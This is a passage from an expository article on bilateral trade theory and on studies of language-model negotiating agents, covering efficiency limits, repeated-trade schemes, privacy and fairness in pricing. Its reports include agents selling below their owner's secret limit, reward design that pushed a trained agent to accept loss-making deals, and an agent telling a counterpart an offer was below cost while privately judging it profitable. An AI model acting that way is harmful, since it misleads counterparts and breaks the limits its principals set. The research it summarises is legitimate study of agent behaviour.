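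| Arrangement | Discount factor | Share of efficient gains | Largest balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of $50 | any | 75% | none |
| Shared account, nearly efficient | 0.67 | 90.1% | $265 |
| Shared account, nearly efficient | 0.95 | 98.9% | $752 |
| Shared account, fully efficient | 0.95 | 100% | $2,969 |

The shares for the nearly efficient account come from simulations. Even the impatient traders in the second row exceed the 84.4 per cent limit for a single sale, although the kind of honesty required of them is harder to secure than the kind required for that limit. The fully efficient version works only when the discount factor is about 0.93 or higher, and for some distributions the construction fails at every discount factor. Getting the last 1.1 per cent of the gains requires an account about four times as large.

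The account is vulnerable to collusion. A buyer and seller who agreed on their reports could withdraw the maximum in every round and keep the balance at its lowest level. Athey and Miller assume that the traders don't collude. The bank's safeguard is that the traders can never borrow more than their collateral.

If neither side can learn the other's current value before reporting, the account is unnecessary, because patient traders can use payments that are right only on average, like those in the formula with b² and s². Lamba also finds that an intermediary adds nothing when the parties know only each other's past reports, but that it makes efficient trade possible in more cases when one party may learn the other's current value. An intermediary also helps when past reports stay hidden and each party sees only its own payments and whether a sale took place. If payments must balance, each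 side can then work out what the other paid or received, which restricts how the payments can depend on the hidden reports.

### Quotas on claims

Parties who trade many items can also keep each other honest with no payment except the price. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) describes a method that limits how often each party may claim each value. In the paper's bargaining example, converted to dollars, a seller's value for an item is equally likely to be $10, $30, $50, $70 or $90, and a buyer's is equally likely to be $20, $40, $60, $80 or $100. The parties negotiate over many items at once, and each must claim each of their five possible values for exactly a fifth of the items. An item sells at the midpoint of the two claims if the buyer's claim is higher.

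In a single sale under the midpoint rule, a seller with a $10 bike gains $25 on average by telling the truth and $28 by claiming it is worth $70. With a quota, a seller who claims $70 for a $10 bike must also claim $10 for a bike worth $70. Against an honest buyer, the average gains are as follows.

| Seller's claims | Gain on the $10 bike | Gain on the $70 bike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | $25 | $4 | $29 |
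| Swapped | $28 | −$35 | −$7 |

The seller collects the same total payment either way, but by swapping the claims usually gives up the wrong bike.

The seller must still lie about some items to meet the quotas. Out of 100 bikes, the number worth $10 to the seller will typically differ from the quota of 20 by about four, so the seller must misstate some values to match it. As the number of items grows, the share of false claims shrinks towards zero and nearly every worthwhile trade takes place. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound on the number of lies and confirmed that the theorem holds with a looser one. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined set of claims for two-party bargaining that makes the remaining loss shrink exponentially in the number of items, rather than polynomially as with the original quotas.

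A party that is as truthful as its quota allows is assured of nearly its full expected gain, whatever the other side does. This is useful to an agent that can't predict its counterpart's strategy. But whoever sets the quotas must know how often each value occurs. If the workshop's costs have risen and the quota is based on last year's, honest claims won't fit the quota. The values must also be independent across items. A seller whose 100 bikes all have the same hidden value faces the same problem as in a single sale, and quotas would force it to make false claims about most of them.

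### Traders who can arrive late

All the arrangements that rely on fees work because a party that refuses to pay loses its later trades. That threat is weak if the party can come back as a newcomer. *Ready to trade?* (Garrett, 2023) considers a buyer and a seller who each become ready to trade at a random date that only they know. Neither can sign anything before their own date. An efficient procedure has to admit them whenever they turn up, since it would otherwise miss worthwhile trades.

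A buyer with no use for a bike this week can then avoid the fee by pretending not to have arrived yet and joining later, when a bike is worth more to them. To make this buyer join now, the intermediary must offer at least as much as the buyer would get by waiting. It must make a similarly good offer next week, which makes waiting more attractive and raises the cost of this week's offer. Garrett proves that these costs add up to exactly what the intermediary would lose by treating every round as a separate sale. In the standard example, it needs the full subsidy of $16.67 for every round in which both sides are present. Neither patience nor quickly changing values reduce that amount.

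The result assumes that the intermediary can't reach the parties before they arrive. If they could sign up before they had any private information, the intermediary could charge them then. The result holds even if the parties must stay once they have joined, but it covers only efficient trade, so it leaves open how close to efficiency an unsubsidised procedure can come. For a platform, the practical danger is letting anyone open an account at any time, because the platform can't tell a new customer from one who has been waiting for a better week to join.

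### What an agent with yes-or-no offers can do

An agent that makes a separate final offer in every round does no better in the thousandth round than in the first. It can gain from the relationship only if payments or promises link one round to another and the parties' values change over time.

An intermediary can run the VCG mechanism using only accepted and rejected offers. It names rising prices to the seller until the seller accepts one, and falling prices to the buyer until the buyer accepts one. The two accepted prices serve as the reported values, and honesty remains best for both sides as long as neither hears the other's answers. The intermediary learns from the answers which trades are worthwhile, but the VCG payments have to be funded by fees that the parties pay to stay in the relationship.

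A seller's agent can use a simpler scheme if the buyer can verify the seller's costs, for example from invoices. Skrzypacz and Toikka note that efficient trade is always possible when only one side has private information at the start. Suppose the workshop's cost and the rental shop's value are new random numbers between $0 and $100 every week. The workshop's agent charges the rental shop a weekly subscription and offers each bike at cost. The rental shop accepts exactly when the bike is worth more to it than the workshop's cost, so every worthwhile sale goes through. Because its answers never affect a later price, it has no reason to refuse a bike that is worth more to it than the price.

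The rental shop expects to gain $16.67 a week before paying the subscription fee. Even in a week when it has no use for a bike, it will pay up to $15 to stay subscribed. The workshop can therefore earn $15 a week, compared with $8.33 from making the most profitable final offer each time.

The scheme depends on two promises. The workshop must not inflate its costs, which it would be tempted to do if nobody could check them. The rental shop must lose its place for good if it stops paying, since otherwise it would subscribe only in the weeks when it wanted a bike. The subscription must also be low enough that even the most pessimistic buyer will commit to it. If the rental shop's value lasts ten weeks on average, a shop whose value starts at $0 expects less than half of the usual gains, and the highest weekly subscription it will commit to falls from $15 to about $7.90. That is less than the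 workshop could earn from final offers if the rental shop answered them honestly. When a counterpart's value changes less often, the agent may therefore have to choose between the efficient scheme and the more profitable one.

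## How people and language models bargain when limits are hidden

The limits in the preceding sections apply to parties who choose their best strategies. Real negotiators may do worse, by missing deals that a good procedure would complete, or better, by being more candid or accommodating than is in their own interest.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyers and sellers exchange offers. During a negotiation, sellers lower their prices and buyers raise theirs. More patient buyers pay less, and experienced traders get better terms. People also bargain differently over cheap and expensive items, because haggling takes the same time and effort whatever the price.

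An analyst who sees only offers and prices can't tell how much trade is lost. Suppose a buyer's last offer for a bike is $60, the seller's is $75, and they don't trade. If the buyer would have paid $72 and the seller would have taken $65, they missed a gain of $7. But they could have made the same offers if the buyer's limit was $62 and the seller's was $74, in which case no price would have suited both. To estimate the loss, the analyst has to infer both limits from a model of how people bargain, and the estimate is only as accurate as that model.

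In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns each side's limit and can therefore count the missed deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites experiments by Davis and Hyndman in which people with private information usually reached agreement with little delay, which Davis and Hyndman attribute to experience, social norms and communication. Researchers can also assign limits to language models, and can run far more negotiations with them than with people.

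### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues built a market in which one model sells an item and another buys it. The items come from 2,332 real listings on Craigslist and Amazon. Each model has a secret limit and instructions never to go beyond it. The seller posts a price, the buyer replies, and they take turns for up to ten rounds. On each turn a model can make a binding offer, answer one, send a message, look up the item's past prices or leave. Because offers are separate from messages, the researchers can calculate each side's gain without interpreting the text. The instructions also include bargaining advice, such as opening aggressively.

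The five models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items. The table shows results for the 400 items where a worthwhile deal existed, with each model's share of the gains averaged over the deals it closed.

| Model | Share of gains as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share of gains as seller | Deals closed as seller |
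|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

o3 got the largest share as both seller and buyer, and it also closed the most deals, although one might expect a tough negotiator to close fewer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit on average, compared with about twice for the others. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55 per cent of its remaining margin per round. At that pace, a seller who values a bike at $40 would ask $122, then $77, then $57. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

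Gemini 2.5 Pro was the slowest to concede as a seller, giving up 43 per cent of its margin per round. It earned a large share on each sale but had the lowest deal rate of any seller. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest as a buyer, finished last on both share and deal rate. These are associations among five models that differ in many other ways, so they don't prove that a higher opening price would help any particular agent.

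For the other 200 items, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so any sale would break at least one limit. Buyers exceeded theirs in at most 0.4 per cent of these negotiations. Sellers were less reliable, with rates from zero for o3 to 2.3 per cent for GPT-4.1. Most of these failures occurred when o3 was the buyer. Against o3, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5 per cent of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent, which left a bike's owner worse off than having no agent. A program that checks every price against the limit before the agent can accept would prevent such sales.

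#### Training an agent to hold out or to close

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1, with rewards that depended partly on their share of the gains.

The two training stages had opposite effects. Before training, the larger model, selling to GPT-4.1, closed 97 per cent of worthwhile deals and took 39 per cent of the gains on them. After the imitation stage, it took well over half of the gains on each sale but closed only 49 per cent of the deals. Because its share did not exceed 68 per cent in any price range, it captured at most a third of all available gains, down from 38 per cent before training. After the second stage, it closed 99 per cent of deals and its share fell back to 40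 per cent.

For the smaller model as a seller, sales below its limit fell from 4 per cent to at most 0.5 per cent after imitation, then rose after practice to 4 per cent against GPT-4.1 and 6.5 per cent against o3-mini, which it had not trained with. The reward explains much of this reversal. An agent earned no reward for its share of the gains whether it walked away or accepted a loss. Only a deal could earn that reward, so the training favoured agreement even when no worthwhile deal existed. Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for breaking the limit.

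All five models in the tournament date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Tests of newer models help separate three abilities that a deal rate or an average price combines: estimating the other side's limit, using that estimate, and closing worthwhile deals.

### Estimating the counterpart's limit

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models give explicit estimates of their counterpart's limit, urgency and bargaining stance in every round of a negotiation. The counterpart was a computer program with known settings, so the researchers could grade the estimates. Each model took part in the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which offered no worthwhile deal.

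Twelve of the models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, closed at least 95 per cent of the worthwhile deals. Even a simple script that gave up 30 per cent of its remaining margin with each offer closed 99.9 per cent. But the script captured only 39 per cent of the available gains, compared with 52 to 69 per cent for the twelve models.

For every leading model, the combined error in its estimates stayed level or grew over ten rounds, even though each round brought another offer to learn from. Most of that error concerned the counterpart's stance, so estimates of the limit alone may have improved. Better estimates also did not guarantee better prices. Grok 4.20 had the smallest error of all 13 models but ranked ninth by gains.

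Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the missing information in two steps. They first supplied the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, calculated from the offers so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1 per cent of the gap between its usual result and that of a reference strategy computed for the simulator; for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, it closed 18 per cent. When the researchers revealed the actual traits, Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the reference strategy and Grok 4.20 roughly matched it.

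These models could therefore act on a known limit, but information about how likely each possible limit was helped them little. This is a serious weakness in an agent that learns from accepted and rejected offers. If a buyer accepts $50 and refuses $75, the agent can infer only that the limit lies between those prices, so it has to base its next offer on how likely each limit in that range is.

The program was also easier to read than a strategic buyer would be. Its offers always moved towards its true limit, and it did not consider how its answers might affect later prices. The rental shop that refuses $62.50 in the hope of paying $56.25 would be harder to read. Even so, every model captured less when the program's messages contained honest, useful clues to its stance than when they did not.

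### Using what the agent knows

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Salesforce researchers, reports that an agent may understand its counterpart and still gain nothing from it. In the study, two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the purchase of a car and must settle ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents receive a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers score each agreement for each party from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (that party's ideal contract).

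| Who has the list | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The seller did worse when it alone had the list, and the buyer did better. The seller's written reasoning showed that it had usually understood the buyer's priorities, but it tended to concede what the buyer wanted without asking for much in return. If the buyer got its preferred model or interior, for instance, the final price was hardly any higher. The first price either side proposed was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the buyer or seller cared about money.

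Requiring the agents to name something they wanted in exchange for each concession did not make the agreements more efficient. When both sides had the ranked lists, the requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent. The lists show which terms the other side cares about but not the worst contract it would accept, so these results are weaker evidence about an agent that knows a counterpart's reservation value.

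Exact values were easier to use, at least when a single offer decided the outcome. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Their bargaining game is the standard example on a different scale, with the seller's and buyer's values drawn from a uniform distribution between $20 and $100. In the first condition, each agent knows this distribution and its own value. In the second, both also learn that a worthwhile deal exists, and in the third, they learn both values. Each model bargains with a copy of itself twice for each of 15 pairs of values, once with the seller starting and once with the buyer.

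When the seller made the only offer, all ten models earned more as sellers if they knew the buyer's exact value than if they knew only that a deal was possible. GPT-5.1's share of the gains on completed sales rose from 69 to 97 per cent. When the buyer made the offer and both sides knew the values, the seller's share fell from 27 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

These figures are close to what theory predicts. A seller with a reservation value of $40 who doesn't know the buyer's value should ask $70, as in the earlier bike example. Buyers who accept are then equally likely to have any value from $70 to $100. The seller's share of the gains on completed sales averages ln 2, or 69 per cent, and this average is the same for every other seller. If the buyer makes the offer, the seller's average share is 31 per cent. The match may be partly luck, because the researchers chose equal numbers of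 pairs with small, medium and large gains.

Most models followed the theory less closely in longer conversations. With six messages, the side that starts still makes the last offer. If both sides know the values, a strategic starter should hold out for nearly all the gains, and the other side should accept. Grok 4.7 sellers came close to this, taking 99 per cent of the gains when they started and 17 per cent when the buyer did. GPT-5.1 sellers took 75 per cent when they started and 33 per cent when they did not. Several other models also divided the gains more evenly in longer conversations. An owner who wants the highest price may find such an agent too generous, while a platform that wants both sides to return may prefer it.

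### Closing worthwhile deals

In Liang and Xu's test, the agents reached a deal almost every time, but rarely the most efficient one. A seller and a buyer negotiate the quantity of a product and the total payment. Both know that the seller's cost is $30 a unit and the retail price is $60, but only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set, where each model bargained with itself, they compared the results with an equilibrium in which both sides use every offer to update their beliefs.

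The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of cases and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains. In equilibrium, the parties would capture essentially all of them. Of the missing 4.6 percentage points, 2.9 came from contracts for the wrong quantity, 1.1 from failed negotiations, and 0.6 from contracts that lost money for one side.

The agents also took longer, averaging 2.98 rounds instead of 1.25. If each round of delay reduces a deal's value at the experiment's rates, the models lose a third of the possible gains, compared with under 4 per cent in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test because a round between software agents takes seconds, though delay would be costly if a manager had to approve every offer.

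The strongest models captured 98.9 per cent of the gains and never accepted a contract that lost money. The weakest group accepted such a contract in 19 per cent of negotiations, and two older models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of them.

The agents' tactics only partly resembled the equilibrium. A buyer with high demand can gain by pretending that demand is low, and the models' reasoning shows that they sometimes tried this. Impatient buyers tried it least often, although the theory predicts that they should try it most. Sellers who moved first typically proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand. In equilibrium, they would make an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, which would reveal the buyer's type. The models also split the gains more evenly than the theory predicts. When buyers were much less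 patient than sellers, they got 40 per cent of the gains, compared with 13 per cent in equilibrium.

Models do worse when contracts are harder to negotiate. Sajja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had models negotiate catering contracts in a simulation with changing prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that would benefit both sides. A simple rule that gradually lowered its demands did better without revealing private information either, so secrecy alone can't explain the models' shortfall.

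### Separating poor bargaining from the theorem's limit

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to most of these experiments. In Liang and Xu's game, only the buyer has private information, and full efficiency is possible in equilibrium. The counterpart in Zhang and colleagues' test is a fixed program that does not choose its best strategy. When Erdogan and colleagues reveal both values, neither side has private information. The theorem therefore does not imply that the agents had to lose any gains from trade in these cases.

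The theorem does apply to the values in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, which used a Craigslist item's listed price as the high price and half of it as the low price. If those are $200 and $100, the seller's value is uniform between $60 and $90 and the buyer's between $40 and $210. Myerson and Satterthwaite's condition then requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's by at least $75 on average across completed trades. If every mutually beneficial trade took place, the average difference would be only $67.78. As in the standard example, the best unsubsidized rule drops the trades with the smallest differences, in this case those below $14.38.

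| Values | Smallest difference that leads to a sale | Worthwhile trades completed | Share of efficient gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard example, both values between $0 and $100 | $25 | 56% | 84.4% |
| Craigslist item priced from $100 to $200 | $14.38 | 89% | 98.9% |
| Amazon item priced from $100 to $130 | $13.32 | 77% | 94.8% |

With uniform values, no other unsubsidized, voluntary procedure completes a larger share of worthwhile trades, because the trades with the smallest differences between the buyer's and seller's values also contribute most to violating the condition. Craigslist items make up 60 per cent of the catalogue. If the test items had a similar mix, strategic parties could close at most about 94 per cent of worthwhile deals overall, even if they closed every one on the Amazon items. As a buyer, o3 closed 98 per cent, so at least one side must have been agreeing more readily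 than its interest warranted, or misjudging the market.

The same agents may also have wasted gains that strategic parties would have kept. Across all pairings, they closed about 94 per cent of worthwhile deals. If the failed deals were spread evenly across small and large gains, the agents lost about 6 per cent of the total gains. For a Craigslist item, the unavoidable loss for strategic parties is 1.1 per cent. A pair of agents can therefore complete more deals than the theorem allows strategic parties to complete, yet capture a smaller share of the gains.

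Researchers can tell these cases apart by plotting the chance of agreement against the difference between the two limits. If the agents bargain as well as the theorem allows, nearly all the failures will be below the threshold in the table. Failures above it come from poor bargaining, a poor choice of procedure, or both. Frequent sales below it suggest that the agents are not acting strategically. For this comparison, researchers would have to draw the pairs of values at random, include pairs that should not trade, tell both agents the distributions, and report the share of gains captured as well as the number of deals. Erdogan and colleagues tell the agents the distributions but use only 15 pairs, all of which should trade, so their average agreement rate is not directly comparable with the theorem's limit.

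The benchmark should also match the bargaining rules. If one side can make only a single offer, its most profitable strategy in the standard example completes half of the worthwhile trades and captures 75 per cent of the gains. An agent that reaches 75 per cent under those rules has bargained well, even though a different procedure could reach 84.4 per cent.

A single failed negotiation can sometimes be diagnosed without these averages. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 5 is selling an item worth $22.40 to it and $26.60 to the buyer, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 offers $25. Sonnet works out in its private reasoning that this would be profitable, but replies that the price is below its cost and asks for $34. GPT-5.1 then makes a final offer of $26, which Sonnet also refuses. The first refusal might have been good strategy, since a better offer could follow and did. The second was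 a mistake, because the rules allowed no more offers and Sonnet gave up a gain of $3.60. The best unsubsidized rule would not have arranged this sale either, because it requires the two values to be at least $20 apart on this scale and they differ by only $4.20, but the theorem doesn't explain why Sonnet turned down a profitable final offer.

Another check is to repeat the negotiation with both values revealed. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 70 per cent of negotiations when both sides knew only that a deal was possible, and in 93 per cent when they knew both values. Secrecy can't explain the 7 per cent of negotiations that failed with both values known. Revealing the values may also change how the agents bargain, so the difference between the two rates is only a rough measure of how many deals secrecy prevents.

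In some markets, agents did worse when they knew more about each other. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Claude Opus 5.5 captured 95 per cent of the possible gains when the agents knew only the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost. It captured 64 per cent when they knew every value and cost, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so their prices met less often.

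An agent's high deal rate may depend on honesty that another agent could exploit, so it needs a separate test. Models differ widely in how honest they are. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is always the best choice. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials, and another did so in only one, although its other bids were close to its true value. Researchers could test whether an agent's results would last by training a counterpart specifically to bargain against it. If the trained counterpart earns much more than an ordinary one, the agent's high deal rate depends on opponents who have not yet learned to exploit it.

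## What it would mean to respect a counterpart's private value

When an agent can exploit an honest counterpart, respecting that counterpart's private value can mean leaving them free to refuse, learning no more about the value than the trade needs, telling them honestly how it will use their answers, or leaving them a fair share of the gains. A procedure can pass one of these tests and fail the others, and some of the tests conflict.

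### Freedom to refuse

Individual rationality, in everyday terms, means that each party is free to refuse a deal. This protects a counterpart only weakly. If a buyer would pay up to $70 and the seller's agent uses that information to ask for $69.99, the buyer can still refuse but gains only one cent by accepting.

In the standard example, being free to opt out after learning one's own value reduces the gains from trade by 15.6 per cent. People who had to commit before learning their values could trade efficiently without a subsidy, though some would expect a loss once they learned them.

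In a long relationship, refusing can mean losing future deals. A rental shop that stops paying its subscription loses all later trade with the workshop. The arrangement is still voluntary, but the shop has less real choice if no other workshop supplies bikes.

### Learning no more than the trade needs

*Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) gives an exact test for unnecessary learning. A procedure is contextually private if it distinguishes between two possible values of one person only when those values would lead to different outcomes, holding everyone else's values fixed. A seller's single final offer passes, because the buyer's yes or no decides whether there is a sale.

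An intermediary that posts $50 to both sides fails the test if it asks them separately. Suppose the seller accepts and the buyer then refuses. The sale would have failed whatever the seller had said, yet the intermediary now knows that the seller would take $50. If a sealed device reported only whether both had accepted, the intermediary would learn nothing beyond the outcome. Seeing only the outcome need not slow its learning much if values are independent and the budget only has to balance over many trades.

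#### How single answers add up

Cosson and colleagues describe a take-it-or-leave-it price as a way for people to communicate one bit without revealing their private information. That description is fair for one answer but not for a series. Suppose a seller's agent makes seven offers to a buyer who would pay up to $70 and always answers honestly.

| Offer | Answer | Range left for the buyer's value |
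|---|---|---|
| $50 | yes | $50 to $100 |
| $75 | no | $50 to $75 |
| $62.50 | yes | $62.50 to $75 |
| $68.75 | yes | $68.75 to $75 |
| $71.88 | no | $68.75 to $71.88 |
| $70.31 | no | $68.75 to $70.31 |
| $69.53 | yes | $69.53 to $70.31 |

The first answer leaves a range of $50, and the seventh leaves 78 cents. Even if the agent picks its prices at random between $0 and $100, 99 offers narrow the range to about $2 on average. Old answers remain informative unless the buyer's value changes.

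How much an agent learns depends on its goal. An intermediary that wants the workshop and the rental shop to trade can stop searching once both accept $62.50. If it saw who refused each earlier offer, it knows each side's limit only to within $12.50. One that wants the largest margin keeps testing offers until it knows both limits almost exactly.

Staying silent may not keep a buyer's value private if an intermediary can work it out from the item's features and other people's answers.

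#### What a learned price gives away

A price can also reveal something about the people whose data produced it. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that changing any one person's data changes the probability of each possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 11 per cent when ε = 0.1. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can combine this guarantee with near-optimal results for every distribution of values. The usual private method picks from a list of prices fixed in advance, but a market may require one exact price, such as $50.37, that no such list is sure to include.

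If the densities are bounded, privacy requires little extra data. The algorithm chooses from its list at random, strongly favouring prices that would have done well on the data. To come within α of the best fixed price, it needs about 1/α² + 1/(εα) observations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For an accuracy of $1 on the $100 scale and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 observations plus 1,000 for privacy, or a tenth more. Privately learning the most profitable procedure takes about 100,000 observations when values are uniform. These guarantees protect traders from outsiders who see the result, but the intermediary still holds the data, which in this model are people's actual values.

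### Honesty about how answers will be used

An agent might tell a buyer that it is asking about prices for market research, and then charge the $70 that the buyer named. The buyer was free to refuse, but answered only because of a false belief about how the agent would use the answer.

Haupt and Hitzig quote a lawsuit in which Texas and other states make a similar allegation against Google. According to the complaint, Google encouraged advertisers to bid their true values in auctions where the winner paid the second-highest bid. Google then allegedly used their past bids to set a personal minimum price for each of them in later auctions.

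An auctioneer cannot misuse losing bids that it never learns. Haupt and Hitzig describe an auction in which each bidder fills one unsigned envelope for each possible price, stating whether their bid is above that price. The auctioneer opens the envelopes from the lowest price up and stops when only one bidder is left. That bidder then comes forward and pays the price at which the auctioneer stopped. The auctioneer returns the remaining envelopes unopened, so bidders can check what it has learned.

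Deception is a different wrong from taking too much, and it can leave the deceived party better off. A buyer who honestly refuses $50 may gain if the seller breaks a promise to hold that price and asks $25. The harm comes in later dealings, when buyers no longer believe such promises.

Current law on personalized prices mainly requires disclosure. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires businesses to tell consumers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalized a price. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires a legal basis, such as consent, for processing personal data. The two disclosure rules do not limit prices, and they protect only consumers, so they would not help the rental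 shop.

### A fair share of the gains

An intermediary that maximizes total gains has no reason to consider who receives them. In *Fair Online Bilateral Trade*, Bachoc, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) instead score each trade by the smaller of the buyer's and seller's gains. If the seller values the item at $40 and the buyer values it at $70, the score is $5 at a price of $65 and $15 at a price of $55.

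In the standard example, $50 is the best fixed price under either score. At that price, the smaller of the two parties' gains averages $4.17 per meeting, half of what an intermediary could achieve if it knew both values and set the price midway between them.

In other markets the two goals require different prices. Suppose every buyer values an item at $100, while half of the sellers value it at $0 and the other half at $90.

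| Price | Average total gain | Average of the smaller gain | Who trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $25 | only the $0 sellers |
| $95 | $55 | $5 | everyone |

A price of $50 has the better fair score, but it reduces total gains by 9 per cent and shuts out half of the sellers, each of whom would have gained $5 at the higher price. The score rises when people who trade split their gains evenly, so a large, evenly split gain for some can outweigh the exclusion of others.

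#### Fairness requires more learning

If the seller's and buyer's values are fixed, an efficient search can stop at the first price that both accept. Finding the fair price requires locating both values, because the fair price is their midpoint. If the seller's value is $20 and the buyer's is $60, both accept a first offer of $50, but the fair price is $40. The algorithm of Bachoc, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues uses binary search to find the seller's value and then the buyer's. When there are a million rounds, it uses about 20 questions per side, enough to locate each value to within a hundredth of a cent.

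Equal division therefore conflicts with learning as little as possible. It also gives both sides a reason to lie. If the $60 buyer answers as though the item were worth only $30, the price falls from $40 to $25. The algorithm's guarantee assumes honest answers, which a repeat counterpart has little reason to give.

The intermediary can learn a fair price for strangers without learning any one person's value. Suppose a seller who values an item at $20 and a buyer who values it at $60 trade at $50. The smaller gain is the buyer's $10. This is also the most the intermediary could lower the seller's price and raise the buyer's price, by equal amounts, before one of them refused. The algorithm posts each price on a fine grid once. To score $50, it pairs sellers' answers to prices below $50 with buyers' answers to prices the same distance above it, even though the answers come from different meetings.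 This works only if sellers' and buyers' values are independent.

| Values, with a yes or no from each side | Regret for total gains | Regret for the smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair | constant | log T |
| Strangers, independent values | T^(2/3), if densities are bounded | T^(2/3) |
| Strangers, correlated values | T | T |

#### Degrees of fairness

Bachoc, Colomboni and Kaufmann (2026), in *Repeated Bilateral Trade*, ask which scores deserve to be called fair. They require the score to be the equal gain that would be just as good as the actual split, judged on a common scale of welfare. The score must double when both gains double, and it must be zero when one side takes everything. The scores that meet these requirements are the means

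((x^λ + y^λ)/2)^(1/λ),

where x and y are the two gains and λ is zero or negative. At λ = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as λ falls without limit it approaches the smaller gain.

*From Fairness to Efficiency in Repeated Bilateral Trade* (Bachoc et al., October 2026) extends the family to λ = 1, the ordinary average. It replaces the last requirement with a milder one, that moving some gain from the better-off side to the worse-off side must never lower the score.

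| Score | λ | Trade at $65 (gains of $25 and $5) | Trade at $55 (gains of $15 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gain | −∞ | $5 | $15 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | $8.33 | $15 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | $11.18 | $15 |
| Halfway to the average | 1/2 | $13.09 | $15 |
| Average | 1 | $15 | $15 |

The regret rate is T^(2/3) for every λ in the table, although for positive λ this also requires bounded densities. When λ is zero or negative, a platform can gather its data before deciding how much fairness it wants. About 10,000 exploratory offers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are enough to find a price within $1 of the best for all of these scores at once. The choice of λ may matter little in practice. In the market with $0 and $90 sellers, $50 scores higher than any price that lets everyone trade, even when λ = 1/2.

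#### What equal shares cost

Fairness can also apply to each side's average gain instead of to each trade. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag, 2025) shows that requiring equal expected gains can eliminate most of the gains from trade. Suppose an item costs its seller nothing, and the chance that a buyer values it at u dollars or more is 1/u, for u from 1 to 100. If the buyer must do best by reporting that value truthfully, no procedure earns the seller more than $1 on average. If the buyer also may not gain more than the seller on average, their combined average gain is at most $2, out of a possible $5.61.

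Babaioff and colleagues propose that each side should instead receive the same fraction of the most it could expect from any honest, voluntary and unsubsidized procedure. If the seller has no costs and the buyer's value is uniform between $0 and $100, the seller could expect at most $25 and the buyer at most $50. A price of $20 gives them expected gains of $16 and $32, which is 64 per cent of the maximum for each. It achieves 96 per cent of the total possible gains, compared with 89 per cent at $33.33, the price at which their expected gains are equal.

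For any independent distributions, this rule allows at least half of the gains that the best unsubsidized procedure achieves. Tossing a weighted coin to decide who makes the offer achieves this. No higher share can be guaranteed in general, but when the seller has no costs and the buyer's values have a hazard rate that never falls, a fixed price guarantees 91.3 per cent.

### When aggressive prices reduce later trade

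A seller might leave the buyer a larger share out of self-interest. Xie (2026), in *When Trade Produces Knowledge*, models a pricing agent and a buying agent that each have only a rough estimate of what a product is worth to the buyer. Using the product gives better information, so each refusal also means losing a chance to learn.

The model rests on an assumption about trust. Let a be the amount by which the seller's price exceeds a restrained benchmark, and r the buyer's distrust. Each offer changes distrust to

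ρr + γa,

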